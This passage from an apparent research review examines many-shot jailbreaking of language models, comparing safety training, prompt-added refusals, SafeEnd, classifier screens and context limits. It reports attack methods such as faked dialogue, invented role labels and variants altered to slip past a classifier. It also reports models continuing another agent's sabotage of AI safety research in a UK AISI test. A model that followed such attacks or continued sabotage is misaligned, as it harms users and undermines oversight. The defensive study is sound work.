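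Copying is also an unlikely explanation because the coders in the basic team could see shared files but could not message each other. If bad conduct had been spreading through messages, adding a group chat should have made it worse. Instead, the chat partly improved safety on the sepsis task for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

The most reliable remedy was to give one coder authority over the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's average score by 32 points, slightly more than the 24 points by which a single agent had outscored the team. Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help.

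The study tested only Claude models. Copying may matter more in teams whose members talk a lot. In a further set of consulting tasks, agents exchanged messages over several rounds, and one of them updated a proposal in each round. Teams using Opus 4.1 produced proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, while most of the other models showed smaller gaps. Either copying or diffusion of responsibility could have contributed to these gaps. To separate the two, researchers could keep every agent's responsibilities the same and add a message in which one agent excuses a serious risk.

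## Whether safety training removes the effect or delays it

Developers deal with most misconduct by training a model not to engage in it. This training could stop the model from learning from bad examples in a prompt, so that a hundred of them would have no more effect than one. Or it could only make the model less likely to misbehave at the outset, so that an attacker who added enough examples would still succeed. The power law distinguishes these cases, because the exponent falls if the model learns less from each example, while a higher intercept alone means that the attacker needs more examples.

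Published experiments give conflicting results on whether safety training removes the effect or delays it. Anthropic's researchers found that training raised the intercept and left the exponent almost unchanged, but a later study of a small Llama model found that training could nearly flatten the curve.

### Anthropic's training experiments

Anil and colleagues first studied ordinary post-training on general conversations. They tested a model at several stages of supervised learning, in which it imitates good replies, and of reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for replies people would prefer. At each stage, they measured how likely it was to insult a user or help with deception after different numbers of bad examples in the prompt.

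As training continued, the intercept rose, so harmful answers became less likely in short prompts. (One figure caption describes the intercept as falling, but the text and curves show it rising.) The exponent did not fall, and adding examples still made harmful answers more likely. Arora and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning gave a similar but less clear result.

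Reinforcement learning can make a model concentrate its probability on fewer wordings, which could account for part of the rise in the intercept. A particular harmful answer could then become less probable even if the model were just as likely to misbehave overall. To check this, the researchers rescaled Claude 2.0's probabilities to spread them more evenly. The best setting lowered the intercept only a little compared with the rise during reinforcement learning, so this side effect explains little of the change.

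The team then trained models on the attack itself. Each training prompt contained 1 to 10 examples, and the prompts covered every combination of harmless or harmful questions, answers and final requests. The correct final reply was always harmless, so that the models would learn to behave well whatever the prompt showed. The longest run used about a billion tokens.

When the researchers tested this model with up to 30 examples, harmful answers were less likely than before the training, but the exponent was about the same. Harmless examples no longer affected the model's answers, presumably because its rate of harmless answers was already as high as it would go. The training had therefore taught the model to behave well by default, but adding bad examples still made harmful answers more likely at nearly the same rate.

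Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts gave a similar result. To train a smaller version of Claude 2.0, the researchers replaced the harmful requests in the usual training mix with attacks of up to 10 examples, and a reward model penalised harmful replies. This raised the intercept but did not change the exponent. Varying the share of attacks in the mix, up to half, made no real difference. The constant K, the level that the curve approaches in very long prompts, also changed little in every experiment.

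Anil and colleagues conclude that none of this training gave lasting protection. They accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a short context window, but add that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot prompts with another jailbreak. They leave open whether a different kind of training would work better.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" presents less complete evidence for its conclusion about safety training than for the attack itself. For the model given targeted training, it reports results with no more than 30 examples in the prompt, and these results show only the likelihood of chosen answers, not how often the model misbehaved. The claim that hundreds of examples would still defeat the trained model is a reasonable extrapolation from those results.

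### A more hopeful result

Ackerman and Panickssery tried the same idea with longer attacks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of which were many-shot attacks with 8 to 49 harmful requests or 8 to 65 insults. Each attack ended with the assistant refusing the harmful request or answering the harmless question politely. The rest were ordinary conversations, included to preserve the model's manner, and a few number puzzles, to preserve its ability to learn from examples.

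They also tested a defence that needs no training. A company that runs a model can delete the role tags from whatever a user sends, so an attacker who wants to fake a conversation has to invent other labels. Half of the training attacks used invented labels to prepare the model for this.

The tests used four collections of attacks with up to 48 examples. Two of them, one of harmful requests and one of insults, contained new items from the same sources as the training data. The other two came from sources that the training had not used. The table shows the slope, which is the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood, averaged per token, each time the number of examples doubled. A negative slope means more examples made the bad answer more likely.

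| Test set | Original model, tags removed | Trained model, tags kept | Trained model, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training source | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Removing the tags made the original model's slope significantly flatter on all three sets of harmful requests, but not on insults. After training, three of the four slopes were zero or slightly positive, so more examples no longer helped the attacker in those cases. The slope stayed negative on the set from the training source. The original model's slope without the tags had also been steepest on that set, and training cut it by nearly half. The zero or slightly positive slopes on the other two sets of requests show that the model had not simply memorised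 the training attacks.

Ackerman and Panickssery also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judge the replies to 100 attacks from each set. These prompts had 48 examples, or 28 for the third source. The percentages of inappropriate replies, averaged over the two judges, were as follows.

| Test set | Original model, tags kept | Original model, tags removed | Trained model, tags kept | Trained model, tags removed |
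|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training source | 45 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Insults | 96.5 | 63.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Deleting the tags worked about as well as training against harmful requests, but much less well against insults, where Claude classified 73 percent of the replies as inappropriate and GPT-4 classified 54 percent that way. Training nearly eliminated both kinds of misconduct, with or without the tags.

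Ackerman and Panickssery also tried two other methods. Adding directions for "user" and "assistant" to the model's activations either had no effect on the attacks or disrupted ordinary use. Training the model to predict the fake assistant's bad replies as well as the good final one flattened the slopes very effectively, but they dropped this method because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

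### What the training cost

Anil and colleagues had warned that training a model not to learn from bad examples might damage its ability to learn from good ones. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for this by giving the trained model and the original strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "odd" and "even". The prompt contained up to 64 of these examples and no instructions, so a model could learn the rule only from the examples. The trained model did as well as the original.

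This result is encouraging but narrow, because it covers one artificial task and the training had included other number puzzles. It shows that a developer can protect one kind of learning by training on similar tasks, but not what happens to kinds of learning that nobody thought to include.

The training didn't make the model overcautious either. Afterward, it refused fewer of 200 harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, and it refused harmful requests about as often as before. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which could easily be due to chance.

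The clearest drawback of the training was that it worsened the model's style. When the judges compared replies in long everyday conversations, they preferred the original model 53 percent of the time and the trained one about 20 percent. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists, but its refusals were better because it explained the problem and often offered an alternative. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied conversations in the training data would reduce the loss of style.

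### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery say their trained model generalised beyond its training set only when the training data included attacks with invented labels. A model that sees only standard labels may learn to react to the labels rather than to the pattern of misconduct, which would explain this result.

The length of the training attacks may matter just as much. Anthropic's models were trained on attacks with at most 10 examples and tested on attacks with up to 30. The Llama model was trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 examples and tested on attacks with no more than 48, so no test attack was longer than the longest in its training. The flat slopes therefore show that training can remove the effect at the lengths it covers, but not what happens with longer attacks, where Anthropic's team had trouble.

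The model's small size probably helped too, at least with role tags. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that Llama 3.1 8B resisted attacks with invented labels partly because it couldn't identify the speaker. Claude 2.0 had no such difficulty, and changing the labels did not weaken the attack on it. Deleting the tags will therefore probably protect a capable model much less than the table suggests.

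Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tested the same model on prompts of up to 128,000. This makes Ackerman and Panickssery's results less reassuring. For harmful requests from the training source, where the slope still pointed down, they estimate that the trained model would begin to comply after about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as about four times the context window, but it is only a quarter of the length the model can handle.

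That estimate is very rough, because it extends a line fitted to at most 48 examples. The published intercept and slope put the same point at around 500 examples, which would also fit in the window. For this set of requests, the paper's own numbers suggest that training delayed the attack without removing it.

To settle the disagreement, someone could train copies of one large model on attacks of up to 10, 50 and 250 examples, then test every copy on much longer attacks. Half the copies would have invented labels in their training data. If a copy's curve stayed flat well past the longest attack in its training, it would have learned to disregard bad examples in general. If the curve turned down soon after that length, the copy would only have learned to recognise attacks like those in its training.

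### Meta's training of Llama 3

Meta had already tried this kind of training on a commercial scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its models on prompts that showed an assistant behaving unsafely, paired with safe final replies. It reports that this "effectively" neutralised attacks with as many as 256 examples and caused little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

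It is hard to tell how far this success extends. Meta published results for the largest model, with 405 billion weights, from internal tests that it acknowledges outsiders can't reproduce. The final request in each test was unrelated to the examples, which probably weakened the attack, since mismatched examples usually worked less well on Claude 2.0. Meta didn't publish slopes, so its results can't show whether the training changed how fast the model learns from bad examples.

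Tests by other researchers suggest that the smaller models were less well protected. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, the 8B model gave harmful answers to between 21 and 45 percent of requests before they trained it further. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports a success rate of 63.5 percent against the same model on requests from HarmBench. But Kim and colleagues found that the model gave almost no harmful answers at any length when it had an ordinary opening instruction. These studies used different requests and judges, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can look safe on one test and not on another.

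Meta's own findings may partly explain the 8B model's weakness. Smaller models needed a larger share of safety data in training and were harder to make safe without also making them refuse too much.

The 70B model looks more like a case of delay. In Kim and colleagues' tests with an ordinary instruction, it rarely complied after 256 harmful examples but usually did after 512. That would fit safety training that worked only up to roughly the length Meta mentions, although a general breakdown at the limit of the context window could produce the same jump.

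Kejia Chen and colleagues compared two other training methods, MTSA and MUSE, which both train models to stay safe in multi-turn conversations. The table shows the success rates of many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests.

| Model | No added defence | After MTSA | After MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

Both methods cut the success rate by more than half but left a substantial risk. They also had side effects that Ackerman and Panickssery's method seems to have avoided. After MUSE, Llama refused 28 percent of the harmless requests in one test, up from 9 percent. Both methods also slightly lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge.

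This is not a good test of how well training can work against many-shot attacks, because neither method was designed for them. Kejia Chen and colleagues were also comparing these methods with a defence of their own. It also isn't clear how long the attacks were, because they label the figures as results with 32 examples but elsewhere give the same two starting rates as the highest between 32 and 256 examples.

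### How newer models fare

The same study found that larger commercial models were much more resistant. Many-shot attacks succeeded on about 10 percent of requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates still rose somewhat with longer attacks on the other two large models, reaching 10.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3 at 256 examples.

This looks like a big improvement on Claude 2.0, which gave harmful answers to 39 to 73 percent of requests after 205 examples, though different requests and judges could account for some of the difference. The attack still works, and a rate of 10 percent is enough for an attacker who can try many times.

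Resistance to many-shot prompts is also a poor guide to safety in general. On AdvBench, another set of requests, many-shot attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 10.1 percent of the time, while Crescendo, an attack in which the user starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, succeeded every time. Meta's testers had seen a similar weakness in Llama 3 and noted that a model could have difficulty recovering once it had begun to produce harmful content.

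By the end of 2026, all of these models were at least a generation old. The evidence for later models is mostly indirect. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) reports that strong patterns in a prompt could still override refusals in GPT-5.4.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, even over long interactions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of prompts that other models wrote to defeat earlier versions of GPT. In the other, an attacking model adjusts its approach over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

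Both tests included attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. Anthropic's team failed to get this kind of generalisation from training on short attacks. But OpenAI doesn't describe either test as many-shot or report how the success rate changes with the number of bad examples in a prompt. The results make it plausible that Astra resists many-shot jailbreaking well, but they don't show whether its training removed the effect or delayed it.

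OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen requests to its services. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also describes extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An attack that gets past a model's training may therefore still fail against the service people use.

A test of four Claude models comes closer to measuring copying, although it tested the models as agents. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checked whether they would sabotage AI safety research. None did so unprompted. The institute then gave each model a task history in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 Preview in none.

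These low rates suggest that recent models seldom copy serious misconduct just because it appears in their own record. The test is only loosely comparable to many-shot jailbreaking, since each history showed one continuing act of sabotage rather than hundreds of separate examples. UK AISI used a separate model to write the histories and cut them off at various points. Comparing histories cut early with those cut late could show whether a longer record of sabotage makes a model more likely to continue it.

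## Defences that change or screen the prompt

A company can also defend a model without retraining it, by adding text to each prompt before the model reads it, blocking prompts and replies that look dangerous, or restricting what customers can send. In published tests, some of these defences stopped nearly all many-shot attacks, but researchers know less about how the defences affect ordinary use.

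These defences work only if the company runs the model itself, because anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama can run it without them.

### Warnings and refusal examples

Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of added text on Claude 2.0. The first, a defence that Wei and colleagues had proposed, puts examples of refusals before the user's prompt. For the examples, Anil and colleagues recorded Claude 2.0's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand and used the same 20 every time.

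The other defence added a warning paragraph before the prompt and a short reminder after it. The paragraph told the model that the coming question might be an attempt to trick it into going against its values. It also said that the question might be harmless, presumably to discourage needless refusals. The reminder told the model to reply only if doing so fitted its principles.

Against prompts with 205 harmful examples, the refusals lowered the attack success rate only from 61 to 54 percent, while the warning lowered it to 2 percent. Results were similar for shorter attacks.

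The paper's main text says the test requests were about deception, but an appendix says there were 256 from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because in the main experiments the four categories averaged 59 percent with 205 examples, close to the rate without a defence in this test, while deception alone reached 73 percent.

The refusals worked about as well as if each had cancelled out one harmful example. A prompt with 205 harmful examples would then act like one with 185. Judging by the main experiments, that would lower the success rate by about three points. The measured drop was seven points, but chance could explain the difference. Anil and colleagues say more refusals might work better, but they consider it impractical to keep adjusting a defence to the size of the attack.

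The warning worked far better, even though all the harmful examples stayed in the prompt. Claude 2.0 may have still been able to recognise a harmful request after 205 examples of compliance, and needed only an instruction to refuse it. Or the warning may have made the model refuse almost everything. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every test request was harmful. Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on usefulness for future work. Researchers could measure this effect by adding the same warning to harmless requests, including some that only sound dangerous.

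The two parts of the warning were tested only together. The reminder may have produced most of the warning's effect, since it was the last thing the model read before replying.

### One refusal after the request

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Kejia Chen and colleagues describe a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one short exchange to the end of the prompt, after the user's request. In this exchange, a user asks how to get past a system's security checks and the assistant refuses. The same exchange is used for every model and every request.

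SafeEnd was tested on four models against many-shot jailbreaking, an enhanced version of it called PANDAS, and two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and AdvBench, and the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 judged the replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports that SafeEnd lowered the average attack success rate from 76.7 to 2.8 percent, but the eight results behind the second figure average 2.3 percent.

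The table shows the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests with SafeEnd and three other defences that need no training.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Ten refusal examples | 55.0% | 34.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5% | 35.5% | – | – |
| Goal prioritization | 52.0% | 31.5% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
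| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.2% |

A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability. It can catch attacks that contain strings of odd characters, but a many-shot prompt is mostly ordinary prose. Goal prioritization, as tested here, has the model write five replies and ranks them. The process added about 7.5 seconds to each reply from Llama, compared with 0.05 seconds for SafeEnd.

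The position of the refusal made a large difference. Many-shot attacks on Llama with HarmBench requests succeeded 58.0 percent of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5 percent with it in the middle of the harmful examples, and 4.2 percent with it after the request.

### Whether the model still answers the request

Moving the refusal to the end also changes what the model has to respond to. When the refusal is at the start or in the middle, the prompt still ends with the user's request, but with SafeEnd it ends with a completed exchange about something else. The model might then repeat the refusal, ask what the user wants next, or write something unrelated to the original request.

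SafeEnd reduced the success rate of Crescendo and X-Teaming to zero on all four models. A very strong defence could do that, but so could one that stopped the models from addressing the request at all. LlamaGuard-3 would count both as successful, because it checks only whether a reply is harmful.

The best reply to this objection comes from Kejia Chen and colleagues' tests of ordinary use. These are some of the results for Llama.

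| Test | Without SafeEnd | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, percent correct | 78.1 | 77.8 |
| Difficult science questions, percent correct | 29.5 | 29.0 |
| Questions about several long documents, score | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous, percent refused | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Everyday harmless requests, percent refused | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The model solved 78 percent of the mathematics problems, so it was not ignoring the question before the added exchange. The other three models also lost very little on the ability tests. Qwen had the largest relative change in refusals, from 1.6 to 3.2 percent of everyday harmless requests.

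SafeEnd therefore doesn't generally stop a model from answering. But these tests didn't put a series of harmful examples before the question, so they don't show what the model was responding to during an attack. Researchers could test this by ending a many-shot prompt with a harmless question and seeing whether the model answers.

Two other tests would show whether the refusal matters. One would put the refusal immediately before the request, so that the request stayed last. The other would keep SafeEnd's position but replace the refusal with a harmless exchange, such as one about the weather. If the harmless exchange protected the model equally well, the protection would come from the interruption.

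The paper's explanation of SafeEnd also conflicts with how Llama and Qwen process text. Both work from left to right, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A refusal placed after the request therefore can't move the request's activations back towards the region where the model refuses, as the paper says it does. It can only affect later activations, including those from which the model writes its reply. SafeEnd may still work, but not in the way that the theory of implicit fine-tuning suggests.

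### Which attacks the figures describe

Kejia Chen and colleagues say that the attacks in their main table used 32 examples, but the table's rates without a defence match the highest rates in their test of longer attacks. In that test, Llama's rate peaked at 63.5 percent with 64 examples, and Qwen's rose from 22.0 percent with 32 examples to 39.5 percent with 256.

Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The main table is probably mislabelled and gives each model's highest rate at any length. SafeEnd's figures fit this explanation, because the test of longer attacks gives the same 4.2 and 3.5 percent as upper limits for the defended models. If so, the comparison is still reasonable, but it overstates the benefit for Qwen with 32 examples, where the rate fell from 22.0 percent to at most 3.5 percent.

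The attacks were also fairly short. The average prompt for GPT-4o had 2,649 tokens, or about 80 for each of 32 examples. At that rate, 256 examples would take about 20,000 tokens, less than a third of the length of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0.

Correcting the labels probably won't eliminate an effect this large. Before a company relies on SafeEnd, another team should still repeat the tests, ideally with attackers who know about the defence. Kejia Chen and colleagues themselves call for human judges and for attackers who adapt.

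### Screening the prompt

Adding text to the prompt still relies on the model under attack to refuse. A company can instead use a safety classifier to block a dangerous prompt before the main model answers it.

Many-shot jailbreaking should be easy for such a classifier to detect, because it needs many harmful exchanges to work and each one gives the classifier more evidence. In Chen, Wu and Hu's tests of safety classifiers, long inputs made of repeated unsafe text were much easier to catch than unsafe text surrounded by neutral text.

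In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used the classifier Llama-Guard-2-8B to screen prompts for three models, including GPT-4o. The plain many-shot attack never succeeded, but they then altered it so that it got past the classifier.

Their study mainly examined how quickly a company can repair a screen after someone gets past it. They gave the defence a few successful jailbreaks of six kinds, including the altered many-shot attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each kind, and the researchers trained the classifier on these and on harmless prompts.

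With just one original example of each kind of attack, this defence cut the average success rate by 99.6 percent for new attacks of the same kinds, and by 93.6 percent for modified versions, such as many-shot attacks with more examples. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 1.3 percent with the generated variations and about 12 percent without them. After training, the classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests.

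Peng and colleagues point out that this approach depends on noticing successful attacks. It also suits minor harms better than severe ones. A company can tolerate a few insulting replies and learn from them, but a single reply that helped someone build a weapon could do enormous damage before anyone updated the screen.

### Screening the reply

Screening can also cover the model's replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Both learn from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which the researchers call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

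A helpful-only model generates the training data by writing requests and replies on both kinds of subject. The researchers then vary these, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. After every token, the trained output classifier gives a new score that estimates whether the whole reply will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

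An output classifier is a natural defence against many-shot jailbreaking, because harmful examples make the model more willing to comply but don't make its reply look any safer. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates.

The researchers tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of their questions about weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports succeeded on all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

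Many-shot jailbreaking was "notably absent" from the successful attacks. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the classifiers stop it, since participants chose their own methods and may have preferred others. In the test, the classifiers added much more protection than the model's safety training. On a sample of the participants' prompts, the success rate was about 16 percent for a model with no safety training and 14 percent for one with it. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2 percent, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5 percent.

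The early version was far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, with a longer list of permitted subjects and smaller classifiers, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance. It added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. The jailbreaks drew on published methods, including many-shot jailbreaking, but the paper reports only a combined rate for all of them.

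Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article about the same system, adds the results of a public trial in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Participants could check their answers with an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, but Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could update them in real use.

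### Making screens cheaper

Running a classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, and a classifier given only the reply, without its prompt, can misjudge it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by classifying the prompt and reply together, and by using a check that needs less compute to determine when to run that classifier.

A linear probe calculates a harmfulness score as a weighted sum of the main model's activations. The model already computes these activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion weights, the probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

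The probe checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to the full classifier. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination catches more attacks than either does alone.

The researchers compared four systems, again by having people try to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as serious if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five questions.

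| System | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

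The final system saves a great deal of computation, and it refused only about one in 2,000 ordinary requests in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence that it is also the safest is weaker, because so few serious attacks were found. Even if it were no safer than the 2025 design, there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one serious attack in 198,000 attempts.

Participants spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The system with two classifiers in sequence also passed this test, but experts outside the reward programme later used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for it. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for many-shot attacks.

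These screens covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would not stop a model from copying insults, giving reckless financial advice or encouraging a user to depend on it. A company could write rules for other kinds of misconduct, but some kinds would be much harder to detect. Lies, for example, are harder for a classifier to recognise than insults because it often needs to know the facts as well as the words.

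### Limits on what users can send

A company can also make the attack harder by limiting the length of prompts. At roughly 300 tokens per exchange, a limit of 8,000 tokens would leave room for about 27 examples. That would have greatly reduced Claude 2.0's help with harmful requests, but not its insults, which took only about eight examples to elicit.

Attackers can also make each example more effective by combining methods, which raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 31 to about 40 percent.

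Anil and colleagues consider a shorter context window undesirable because it makes the model less useful. People use long prompts to ask about books, contracts and large programs. An agent also needs room for its own history, which ran to thousands of steps in one coding session that Ding and colleagues studied.

A narrower limit would stop API customers from inserting assistant turns that the model never wrote. ChatGPT and Claude.ai already prevented their users from doing this in 2024. A company could enforce the limit by storing each conversation itself and accepting only new user messages. This would give limited protection, because a user message can still contain text that reads like a conversation, and the attack on Claude 2.0 didn't depend on the usual role tags.

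Developers also have good reasons to write assistant turns, such as showing a model the tone or format they want, shortening a long history, or continuing a conversation that began with a different model. Safety researchers need to write these turns too. UK AISI's test of continued sabotage, for example, depended on invented histories.

### Harmless prompts with many examples

Limiting the number of examples in a prompt would also hinder people who use many examples for ordinary work. A company might show a model hundreds of customer complaints, each labelled with the department that handled it, and then have it sort new ones. Anil and colleagues cite studies of harmless tasks in which the gains from adding examples often levelled off only after a very large number.

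A screen could look for harmful examples instead of counting them, but some legitimate prompts contain those too. A moderator who wants a model to recognise hate speech may need to show it some. Sharma and colleagues similarly put 32 labelled examples in an ordinary Claude model's prompt to compare it with their trained classifiers.

An input screen that flagged any collection of harmful text would block requests to label such text. An output screen would be less likely to block them, because the model's reply is only a label. Reading the prompt and reply together could also help a classifier distinguish these requests from requests to produce more harmful text.
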